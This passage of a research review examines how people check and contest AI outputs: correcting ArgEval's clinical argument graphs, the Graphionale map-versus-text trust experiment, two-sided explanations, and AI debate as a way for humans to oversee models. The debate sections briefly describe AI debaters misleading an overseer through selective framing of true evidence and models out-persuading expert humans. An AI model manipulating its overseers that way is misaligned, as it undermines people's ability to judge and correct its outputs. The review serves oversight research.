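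The test compared ArgEval with two baselines, using two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. In the first baseline, the plain model read the relevant guideline passages and the patient's description and scored each treatment directly. The second, ArgLLMs-O, was an adaptation of ArgLLMs that built a new graph for every patient and treatment. ArgEval had eight variants per model, which differed in whether the graph had one or two layers of arguments, whether the model scored the root claim or left it at 0.5, and whether it wrote its arguments with a template of critical questions, such as whether the patient has any contraindications.

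| Share of labels matched | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.8775 | 0.8630 |
| ArgLLMs-O, four variants | 0.8429 to 0.8676 | 0.8216 to 0.8617 |
| ArgEval, eight variants | 0.4432 to 0.8485 | 0.6284 to 0.8818 |

An ArgEval variant had the highest score, but only two of the sixteen variants beat the plain version of the same model. A hospital without the labels could not have known which variant to pick. With gpt-oss-20b and the root score fixed at 0.5, the template raised the share from 0.6910 to 0.8009 when the graph had one layer, but lowered it from 0.8485 to 0.7006 with two layers. Every variant did worse when the model scored the root, probably because the model had to rate the treatment before receiving any information about the patient.

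Dejl, Williams and Toni think the results vary so much because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient. ArgEval builds its graphs only once and reuses them, so even the variant that generated the most text produced less than half as much as either plain model.

### Correcting one patient's recommendations

For the contestation study, the researchers deliberately chose a middling variant, the one with gpt-oss-20b that had matched 80.09% of the labels. For the 85-year-old man, it got seven of the nine treatments right. It wrongly scored surgery and radiotherapy with a total dose of 60 gray (Gy) at 0.51 each, ahead of temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug that was a possible treatment for him.

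The radiotherapy graph had four supporters, to the effect that 60 Gy suits patients in good condition, and two attackers, to the effect that 40 Gy is usually more appropriate for elderly patients. The researchers lowered the supporters from between 0.87 and 0.93 to 0.75 each, and raised the attackers from 0.85 and 0.8 to 0.97 and 0.9. Under DF-QuAD, the changes work out as follows:

| 60 Gy radiotherapy | Pooled support | Pooled attack | Final strength |
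|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9999 | 0.9700 | 0.5150 |
| After | 0.9961 | 0.9970 | 0.4995 |

This was just enough to bring the treatment below the threshold of 0.5. If the researchers had lowered the supporters to 0.8 instead of 0.75, it would have stayed above. They seem to have fitted the scores to the result they wanted, much as Yin and colleagues' algorithm does with link weights. With four strong supporters, the pooled support is so close to 1 that even perfect attackers could barely outweigh it. It would have been cleaner to add a condition to the supporters so that they no longer applied to elderly patients. The original attackers would then have reduced the score to 0.015, and the graph would have recorded the medical reason.

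For surgery, the arguments and their conditions were right, but the language model had not inferred from the word "thalamus" that surgery was unsafe. The researchers clarified the descriptions of two facts in the shared list. One now states that removal is not possible if the tumour infiltrates deep structures such as the thalamus, and the other includes the thalamus and the brainstem among the critical structures. Surgery's score fell from 0.51 to 0.02.

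This second correction in effect gives a language model a better instruction, but the model may not interpret the revised description as its author intended. The correction therefore has no guarantee like DF-QuAD's, which ensures that raising an attacker's score never helps the claim.

After both corrections, all nine of the man's treatments matched their labels. On the full set, the share of matches rose from 0.8009 to 0.8784, a net gain of about 251. Only two of these were his, so the corrections carried over to other cases.

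The final figure is also slightly above the plain model's 0.8775, but only by about three labels out of 3,240. The models sampled their output at random and the paper reports one result per variant, so a difference this small could easily be luck. The plain model also wasn't given the two clarifications. The researchers could have added them to its instructions, where they would have applied to every patient too. This might have raised its score just as much, though it would not count as global contestability by the paper's definition, because nobody can see how a plain model uses its instructions.

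The test patients also made it easy for corrections to carry over. There were only three tumour locations, so a sentence about the thalamus was relevant to 120 of the 360 patients, and the mention of the brainstem may have helped with another 120. Real patients vary in far more ways. The researchers made the corrections themselves, knew the rules behind the labels, and measured the gain on the same set they had taken the patient from. They suggest user studies as future work, so it remains open whether a doctor who did not know the labelling rules would have found equally good corrections.

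### How a wrong correction spreads

Suppose a fit 75-year-old has a tumour in the frontal lobe that surgeons could remove safely, but a heart condition makes any operation too dangerous. The four arguments about surgery give it a score of 0.63. To stop the system recommending surgery, his doctor raises the score of the argument about older patients from 0.7 to 0.97, which lowers surgery's score to 0.495.

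She is right about him, but if the system treats frontal-lobe tumours as safe to remove, her change also withdraws the recommendation from all 36 test patients aged 75 or 85 who have such a tumour and a Karnofsky score of 50 or more. None of them has a heart condition. She should have added a new argument that applies only to patients with heart conditions.

Research on a simpler kind of model suggests that people often make unhelpful corrections when they react to individual results. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 machine-learning practitioners to improve a program that classifies texts as positive or negative. Participants could add or remove the words and phrases it relied on. On average, their edits did not improve the program, and even those who ended with a better version saw its performance rise and fall along the way.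 Simulated edits on other datasets and with other learning methods gave the same result.

Wu and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other tasks. They expect people to do better when contributing expert knowledge instead of adjusting details, and when they see how the whole model behaves before changing it. Writing an argument with a medical condition attached uses more of a doctor's knowledge than deleting a word does, so ArgEval may be less prone to the problem. Changing a score from 0.7 to 0.97 is the kind of adjustment they advise against.

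### Corrections that must keep earlier cases right

De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2025) build a safeguard into the correction method in *Learning to Contest Argumentative Claims*. Their system learns general rules from examples of correct verdicts. In a loan example like the one from Leofante and colleagues, a bank's system has learnt from two applicants: Claudia, who should get a loan, and Bob, who should not. The system counts any leave as a career break, so it refuses Jo, who has been on maternity leave.

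To contest this, a person only has to state the verdict she wants. The system then searches for an exception that gives Jo a loan while Claudia still gets one and Bob still does not. The resulting rule is that leave counts as a break unless it is maternity leave, and it applies to every later applicant.

However, the person contesting the verdict does not choose the exception. If the bank's records also showed that Jo rents her home and Bob does not, "unless the applicant rents" would fit all three examples equally well, so someone still has to check whether the new rule makes sense.

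Protecting earlier examples is also only as reliable as the examples themselves. A mistaken objection is accepted if no earlier example contradicts it, and a mistaken earlier example can block a justified objection. De Angelis and colleagues leave to future work the problem of people changing their minds about past verdicts.

The method was tested on six standard datasets. It first learned rules from 90% of the examples, and then ten more examples were added one at a time. Adjusting the existing rules was always faster than learning them again. On a dataset about mushrooms, adjusting them took at most 12 seconds, while relearning took eight to ten minutes. The added examples kept the datasets' own classifications, so the test included no deliberately mistaken objections. The paper reports speed and the number of rules, but not accuracy on new cases.

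### Checks on general corrections

ArgEval could use a looser version of this safeguard. If a hospital keeps the facts extracted for each patient, a program can recompute every past recommendation under a proposed score change and list the ones that would change, without using a language model. The doctor of the man with the heart condition would see that 36 other patients would lose their recommendation for surgery, and a colleague could review the list before the change took effect. Revised descriptions of facts take longer to check because a language model has to read every case again.

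The list shows which recommendations would change but not whether the old or the new ones are right. To find out, the hospital needs cases that have trusted answers and that the person making the correction has not seen. Wu and colleagues set aside such cases in their experiment because people who repeatedly check their edits against the same data can end up fitting the edits to it. The cases also have to include the patients at risk. Testing on a set with no older patients who have frontal-lobe tumours would not have revealed the doctor's mistake.

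Hospitals already use many general rules to trigger alerts for staff, and their experience suggests that checking the rules before release is not enough. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* reports that defects in these alert systems are surprisingly common, and that an alert's failure to appear can go undetected for long periods. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes a 2016 analysis that found existing testing, monitoring and feedback inadequate for catching faults before they reach users.

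The faults can come from shared definitions like those in ArgEval's list of facts. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases of needless or missing alerts. A common cause was a shared list of ways to give a drug that included some that don't carry it to the whole body. A doctor using ArgEval may notice an odd recommendation but overlook a treatment that was ranked lower because of a faulty description.

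A rule that was right when written can also go wrong later. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic. In April 2023, staff suddenly began overriding one alert much more often. It warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. A technical team found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Interviews revealed several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19 around that time.

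The trend in overrides revealed this problem, which testing the alert on older cases would have missed. A hospital using ArgEval could likewise track how often doctors reject recommendations that depend on a corrected argument. If it also recorded who made each correction, why, and which patient prompted it, it could find the corrections that a new guideline had made obsolete and undo only those.

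## Graphionale: a test of argument maps against plain text

Researchers have tested few of the systems described so far on people who had to find a mistake. The closest test of a drawn argument is *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which showed people a language model's reasoning either as an argument map or as text with the same content. An *argument map* is a diagram with one statement in each box and arrows that mark support or objection. The maps helped people reject wrong answers to puzzles posed in words, but made them worse at judging answers to puzzles posed in pictures.

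### Designing the maps

Wang and colleagues first asked ten people from their institution, all daily users of language models, to compare written explanations with an early version of the maps. Boxes that held whole sentences saved them no effort. "I still had to read a lot of text," one participant said. The participants wanted short labels, colours or symbols to tell support from objection, and a layout that matched their habit of ruling out options one by one. They also wanted few boxes at first, with more detail on demand. One suggested three to four layers of three to five boxes each, or 9 to 20 boxes in total.

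In the finished system, the language model GPT-5.4 breaks the case for an answer into single statements, links them, and condenses each one to a few words. In a puzzle about when somebody could have gone to the park, one box reads "5am–6am", "walking toward", "Statue of Liberty". Readers can hover over a box to see the full sentence, and they can open or close branches. The model also turns the map into text with headings and bullet points, so the test compared the maps with fairly well organised prose.

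### The experiment

The main study had 204 participants, recruited online in the United States. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned each to maps or text, and to verbal or visual puzzles. The easy verbal puzzles were about schedules. In the hard ones, participants had to work out the order of seven objects or the result of a series of swaps. In the visual puzzles, they chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes, as in some intelligence tests.

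Each person answered 15 questions, ten of them hard. They first answered each one alone, then read the model's *rationale* (its case for an answer) and gave a final answer. Ten of the rationales argued for the right answer. The other five argued for a wrong answer that the researchers had given the model to defend.

They used four measures of trust:

- *Appropriate trust* is the share of all questions on which the person accepted a right rationale or rejected a wrong one.
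- *Over-trust* is the share of wrong rationales that the person followed.
- *Under-trust* is the share of right rationales that the person rejected.
- *Error correction* is the share of wrong rationales that the person rejected in favour of the right answer.

A person who rejects a wrong answer and then picks another wrong one avoids over-trust but does not correct the error.

The table shows the effect of maps compared with text, in percentage points. The starred values, none of which is statistically significant, follow from the paper's estimates of how this effect differed between the two kinds of puzzle.

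| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | +3* | −17 |
| Over-trust | −14 | +11* |
| Under-trust | +3* | +19 |
| Error correction | +13 | −23 |

On verbal puzzles, maps reduced over-trust by about as much as they increased error correction, so nearly all the people who stopped following a wrong rationale also found the right answer. On the hard verbal questions, over-trust fell by 20 points and error correction rose by 18.

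Appropriate trust on those hard questions rose by only 6 points, just short of statistical significance. Four of the ten hard rationales were wrong, so a 20-point fall in over-trust should have added 8 points by itself. The 2-point shortfall implies that map readers also rejected correct rationales about 4 points more often.

Wang and colleagues found no significant benefit on easy verbal questions and conclude that maps help only when the reasoning is hard. That conclusion is less certain than the benefit itself, because each person saw only one easy question with a wrong rationale. The overall and hard-question figures imply that maps cut over-trust on the easy question by about 9 points, an effect that a test with one such question per person could easily miss. On visual puzzles, the maps did harm on both easy and hard questions.

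### Preferred and effective formats

On both verbal and visual puzzles, participants were more satisfied with the format that worked less well. On verbal puzzles, map readers rated their format 0.76 points lower for satisfaction and 0.72 points lower for usability than text readers did, on a 7-point scale. On visual puzzles, map readers gave higher ratings for satisfaction, engagement and helpfulness. Map readers rated their format as more demanding on both kinds of puzzle. Each participant used only one format, so these are differences between groups, and nobody chose between the formats.

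It also casts doubt on the design rules from the preliminary study, which are based on what ten people said they would like. Map readers in the main study rated all four design features helpful, with detail on demand highest at 5.66 out of 7. But some of these ratings came from people whom the maps misled, and the experiment did not test any feature separately.

Other studies have found similar gaps. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates in a meal, using advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted or liked the system more did worse. People given ordinary explanations identified the right ingredient in only 8% of these cases, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Designs that made people think first, such as by making them wait for the AI's suggestion,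 raised the figure to 27%.

Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, found that users thought graphs were more usable than lists of influential features, but showed better understanding with text when tested.

The gap also appears between different kinds of text. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people a model's reasoning in six formats. In the favourite, with 13 votes, the model stated a plan and then carried it out. Plain step-by-step reasoning got 11 votes. But readers located a planted error 95.5% of the time in the plain version and 57.1% of the time in the planned one. They also raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct plain versions and 19.2% of the correct planned ones. The false-alarm rates would fit two in 26 and five in 26, so that difference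 may be luck, but the difference in locating errors is much larger.

However, people do sometimes prefer the format that helps them. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 students check solutions to school maths problems. Students with an interactive graph judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for those with plain text, and they were also the most satisfied. Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. But the students also had to name the faulty step, and the gap there was larger, with 85.2% correct for the graph and 66.1% for plain text. The graph did not do significantly better than two other interactive formats, one of which was ordinary text shown a step at a time with coloured highlights. The improvement may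 therefore come more from the stepwise display and highlighting than from the boxes and arrows.

A council choosing between ways to display verdicts could deliberately include some wrong verdicts and count how many its members catch and how many right ones they reject. It shouldn't rely on a satisfaction survey instead.

### People who like effortful thought

Before the puzzles, Wang and colleagues used four statements, including "Thinking is not my idea of fun," to measure *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The maps reduced over-trust more among people who scored high. When the researchers split the verbal group at the median score, the maps reduced over-trust by 19.5 points among high scorers but did not reliably change it among low scorers.

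Across both kinds of puzzle, each standard deviation of need for cognition made the maps' effect on over-trust about 14 points more favourable, but their effect on under-trust about 7 points less favourable. There were twice as many right rationales as wrong ones, so these changes roughly cancel out, which fits the finding that need for cognition made no significant difference to the maps' effect on appropriate trust. People who enjoy thinking seem to have become more sceptical of mapped reasoning in general, without getting better at telling good reasoning from bad.

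Wang and colleagues describe the maps as a scaffold that benefits only readers willing to make the effort. Buçinca and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their designs. When the AI was wrong, the gain in fully correct answers was significant only for people who like effortful thought. But a scaffold should help people accept sound arguments as well as reject unsound ones. If such people were chosen to read the maps for oversight, they would catch more wrong verdicts but also raise more needless objections.

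### Why the effect reversed

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well a diagram fits the problem. In a verbal puzzle, each box can hold one inference, and the arrows show which inferences depend on which. A visual puzzle requires comparing shapes, which map readers have to translate into statements while keeping the grid in mind. They also think the maps gave people a false sense of understanding that replaced checking. On visual puzzles, map readers gave higher ratings than text readers but spent less time per question (28.2 seconds compared with 36.7).

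People seem more likely to have been unable to use the maps than to have gained a false sense of understanding from them. If the maps had made flawed reasoning look convincing, over-trust should have risen clearly, and people should have accepted sound reasoning at least as readily as before. But the rise in over-trust was not significant, and the rejection of right rationales rose by 19 points. About half of the fall in error correction came from people who rejected the wrong answer and then chose another wrong one. The shorter times fit either explanation, since people who give up also finish early.

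The poor fit between statements and shapes is a more plausible explanation, but it cannot be the only one, because the text also described the shapes in words. Wang and colleagues analysed 44 text readers' comments on the visual puzzles, and 12 of those readers asked for markings on the pictures. Something else must have made the maps worse than the text, possibly the shortened labels, since map readers had to hover over each box to see the full sentences that text readers saw. The experiment changed the layout, the wording and the hidden branches at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

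The mistakes also differed between the two kinds of puzzle. Before the experiment, two coders examined 60 maps that argued for wrong answers. Half drew a false conclusion from valid evidence, mostly in verbal puzzles. In 43%, the evidence was false or invented, especially in visual puzzles. The five wrong rationales in the experiment reflected this mix. Arrows draw attention to the step from evidence to conclusion, so they may help readers spot a bad inference but not a false premise. If so, the kind of error matters more than whether the puzzle uses words or pictures. Testing this would require verbal puzzles with false premises and visual ones with bad inferences.

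In the bridge debate, a map, like a dispute tree, would then help a reader notice that C does not answer B, but it would not help them notice that C is false.

### How large a map can be

Verbal-puzzle readers complained about branching more than visual-puzzle readers did (17.5% against 7.8%) and asked for fewer boxes and shorter chains. Wang and colleagues suggest that a map's benefit rises with the number of boxes up to a point and then falls. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not vary the number of boxes independently of the puzzle.

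Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013), in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, did vary the size of the argument. Students spent 15 minutes on an argument about the biological causes of aggression, with either 30 or 50 statements, and then took a memory test marked out of 24. With 30 statements, map readers averaged 10.8 and text readers 7.8. With 50, the averages were 6.5 and 5.3. The researchers had expected maps to help more with the larger argument, but found no evidence that they did. A week later, the maps' advantage was no longer significant.

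The maps' benefit for memory did not extend to understanding. In another experiment from the same paper, students had to say from memory whether each of 12 statements supported or opposed the claim that computers can think. They averaged around seven right answers, when guessing would give six, and the maps did not help. *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool* (2010), an earlier study of 400 students by the same team, also found that maps improved memory but not comprehension.

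A person checking a verdict can keep the graph in view, but its links also become hard to follow as it grows. Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, asked 22 people with a background in computer science to find the shortest path between two points in a diagram. They failed more than half the time on diagrams with 50 or more points when there were six links per point, and on diagrams with more than 100 points when there were two. Measures of mental effort rose with difficulty and then fell, probably because people had given up.

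These limits are only a rough guide for argument graphs. The bridge graph has five links for six arguments, and a larger graph of the same shape might stay readable beyond 100 arguments. If a language model found attacks between most of 40 arguments, the graph would be much harder to follow. A dispute tree with 4,093 nodes, like the one that grew from 31 arguments, would be too large to read. The survey *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018) found that experiments tend to stay within sizes that researchers already assume are usable, so direct evidence is scarce.

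Short labels and closed branches keep a map small, but they can hide information a checker needs. If the label for C reads "inspection, skipped, cables", it omits the year, which would show that C and B are about different inspections. A reader who doesn't know that the mistake is inside a closed branch won't know to open it.

### From puzzles to debate verdicts

The Graphionale maps resemble argument graphs because they contain both supports and objections, but no semantics computed the answer. The model was given the answer and then wrote arguments for it, so the map does not faithfully explain how anyone reached that answer. The reader of a computed verdict also has to understand the rule that produced it. The experiment did not test whether readers understand such a rule, and in earlier experiments drawing a graph did little to make people accept reinstatement.

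The objections in these maps mostly ruled out other options to support one conclusion. In a debate, an opponent argues for a different conclusion. Text explanations that argue both for and against an answer are closer to a debate in this respect than the maps are.

Participants could not edit the maps either. A participant who spotted a mistake just chose another answer and did not have to identify the wrong box or arrow, which someone contesting a computed verdict would have to do. Wang and colleagues suggest editable maps as future work.

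The puzzles also had known answers, and everything needed to check a verbal rationale was in the question. A council member with a transcript can likewise check whether a box matches what a speaker said, but she would need more than the transcript to find out whether the inspectors looked at the cables. The model wrote its wrong rationales on request, for answers picked at random, so their flaws may have been easier to find than those in an argument that had led the model to a wrong answer.

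Finally, a third of the rationales were wrong, far more than would be acceptable in a system that judges debates. If 5 of every 100 verdicts were wrong and maps had the same effects as on the verbal puzzles, readers would follow 0.7 fewer wrong verdicts but reject about 2.5 more right ones. With these effects, maps would reduce total mistakes only if more than about 15% of verdicts were wrong. The rise in under-trust behind this estimate may be due to chance, in which case maps would help at any error rate. A study of debate verdicts would need many more right verdicts than this one had to test whether the rise is real.

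## Experiments with arguments for and against an AI's answer

An explanation can also give reasons to think that the answer itself is wrong, which the Graphionale maps don't do. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether this helps people who can't solve the problem themselves. A council member who must rely on other people's inspections is in a similar position.

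### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight problems in maths, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI's answer was right for four problems and wrong for the other four. Participants had to say whether each answer was right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

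- the answer alone
- the answer and the *reasoning trace*, the raw text that the model DeepSeek R1 generated before answering
- the answer and a summary of that trace
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, in which that model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

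They define *false trust* as the share of wrong answers among those a person judged to be right. Over-trust in the Graphionale experiment was instead the share of all wrong answers that people followed. A person who accepted all eight answers would have a false-trust rate of 50% and an over-trust rate of 100%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
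|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other kinds increase false trust, but their figures contradict both claims. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but all the groups came from the same pool. Summaries, like two-sided explanations, led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. Readers of the raw traces judged just as many answers correctly as readers of two-sided explanations.

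The difference in false trust is also small. Going by the percentages, people who saw only the answer accepted 110 answers, 52 of them wrong, and people who saw two-sided explanations also accepted 110, 45 of them wrong. If the explanations had no effect, a gap of seven or more would arise by chance about one time in three. Palod and colleagues report no significance test for false trust.

They did test other measures, using a regression that allows for differences between participants and between problems. Two-sided explanations produced more correct judgements than the answer alone (p = 0.032) and led people to accept fewer wrong answers than one-sided explanations did (p = 0.017). Both results are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the researchers made four such comparisons for each measure, and neither result would remain significant after the standard correction for multiple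 comparisons. A plain comparison of the percentages doesn't confirm them either. For the gain of 7.3 points in correct judgements over the answer alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.6 to +17.0.

The strong conclusion therefore doesn't follow. Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points, but they also lowered the acceptance of right answers by 6, so part of the effect may be that they make people doubt any answer more. The experiment still gives some reason to prefer two-sided explanations, and a larger study could settle the question.

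The explanations make this plausible. In the paper's sample problem, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer was that the result would be different if someone computed one part as −1 instead of 1, but it included no claim that the AI had done so. A model can list possible slips like this for any answer. By contrast, the objection that an inspection skipped the cables is about something that either happened or did not.

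If only 5 of 100 answers were wrong, general doubt could do more harm than good, as with the Graphionale maps. At the rates in the experiment, readers of two-sided explanations would accept 0.4 fewer wrong answers than readers of reasoning traces, but reject about seven more right ones.

Participants rated one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for two-sided explanations and 56.5% for traces, although the model that wrote the one-sided explanations had not produced the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A muddled trace seems to have been a useful sign that the answer might be wrong, and a tidy explanation of the same answer would have removed that sign.

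### Evidence next to the explanation

Palod and colleagues' participants had no sources to check an explanation against. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that put the sources on the same screen. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims, one of which was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model labelled each claim true or false, and half of its labels were wrong. Participants could open the two documents the model had based its label on. They then chose to use the label or to "do more research".

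One group saw explanations of the label, another saw explanations of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the label and a certainty score.

| | Explanation of the label | Explanation of the certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a right label | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used a wrong label | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

The groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.164), and the explanations did not help people separate right labels from wrong ones. Overall, participants used 73.4% of the right labels and 35.7% of the wrong ones. This gives a false-trust rate of about 33%. That is lower than in any of Palod and colleagues' groups, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

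People said they had relied on the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and on the explanations in 51.8%. Almost everyone opened at least one document. Those without an explanation were the most likely to open all of them (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups), so explanations replaced some of the checking. But one participant used the explanations to find mistakes: "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

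Warren and colleagues conclude that people can assess an AI's output critically because they have access to evidence. This is probably true, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. Participants could also choose "Do more research" without knowing what was wrong, and they chose it even for about a quarter of the correct labels.

Participants used 62.6% of the labels with high certainty scores and 46.5% of those with low scores, even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that labels with high scores were no more likely to be right. A council member might likewise trust an argument more because its base score is 0.9, even if that score is uninformative.

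The practical lesson for debate verdicts is to link each argument to its source. If clicking on C opened the inspection log, a reader could see whether the inspectors had skipped the cables, which a better explanation of why C defeats B would not show.

Disappointing results are common in this field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Explanations and other methods meant to help people do this worked in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

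### When people judge debates between models

In a two-sided explanation, a single model lists reasons for and against an answer without arguing for either side. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and each can respond to the other. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. In both formats, a judge then chooses an answer.

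In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from AI models, which could cite sources and take questions from the judges. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate between AI models, but changed little with a single AI adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

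Many judges changed their answers after hearing a single adviser, which the overall figure doesn't show. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Judges with mainstream views gave up a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Among sceptical judges, final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher with debate, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.2).

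In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. Each participant judged one question. The researchers made sure about half the participants held a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed.

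Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. However, the debate group started well below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had only confused the judges into guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges with 53 right answers after debate, which is not reliably better than guessing. The final gap between debate and the single adviser, about nine points, could also be due to chance in groups of this size. The result agrees with Rahman and colleagues' finding and makes that finding somewhat more credible, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

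Groups did better. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' votes after the debate, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In the groups that discussed the question, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. Discussion had brought people closer to the formal theory in the experiments on reinstatement, but people can agree with the theory without getting the facts right. A council could have its members read the debate and vote separately before they discuss it.

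Debate does not always help judges reach the right answer. Carro and colleagues recount that early experiments in 2022 found that short debates did not improve people's answers to hard reading questions. Later experiments, including one by Khan and colleagues in 2024, gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, and debate worked better than a single adviser. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that, without such a text, AI judges were not consistently more accurate with a debate than when they answered directly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also used AI judges and found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

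The most likely explanation is that debate helps when the debaters can tell the judge a fact she didn't know. This would also explain the mixed results of Carro and colleagues' AI judges, many of which already knew the answers. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. In the bridge debate, a council member would benefit from learning that the inspection skipped the cables, but probably not from hearing a third time why the city needs schools.

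### Models that argue better than debate champions

A judge who hears only one side is at a growing disadvantage, because models have become better at persuasion than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, at persuading members of the public to agree with positions on British policy. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. They raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with help from the AI that had outperformed them narrowed the gap only slightly. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

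The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

The experiment used policy questions without known right answers, so it can't show whether people believe a model as readily when it argues for something false. But Rahman and colleagues' results with single advisers suggest that they often do. A debate offers some protection because the other side has a model too. A length limit might also help, and an argument graph with one short sentence per box imposes one.

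Neither measure prevents a model from misleading people with true statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater's framing of truthful evidence can shape how a human overseer interprets it. For instance, if another team had inspected the cables, C may be true and still mislead the council unless an opponent knows about that inspection and mentions it.

### Judging a debate and checking a verdict

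Debate experiments measure how well people *judge*, which means reading both sides and choosing an answer without being told who has won. A person who oversees an AI judge has to *check* its verdict, using the explanation that comes with it to decide whether to accept it. Good results on judging may not carry over to checking, because the tasks differ in ways that probably make checking harder.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy, with a single adviser, rather than a debate. The same is true of a person given a one-sided explanation of a verdict. If this is right, the relevant figure from Rahman and colleagues is the 60.0% for consultancy, not the 70.1% for debate.

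A winning dispute tree shows both sides, but it pairs each objection with an argument that defeats it. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations leave the reasons against the answer unrebutted, so the reader has to weigh them. Even if these explanations reduce false trust, a winning tree may not, because it presents every objection as refuted.

People also direct their attention differently depending on what they are asked. In trial sessions, Warren and colleagues first asked participants whether each claim was true or false, and people read the documents and largely ignored the AI's label and explanation. So they asked participants whether they would use the AI's label instead, and set a time limit of five minutes per claim. In two further sessions with nearly the same material, participants paid more attention to the AI and checked its answer.

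Each approach can miss mistakes that the other finds. Someone who judges the bridge debate from the transcript may never discover that the language model recorded C's attack on B as support. They may notice that error if they check the graph instead, but overlook an argument that the model left out.

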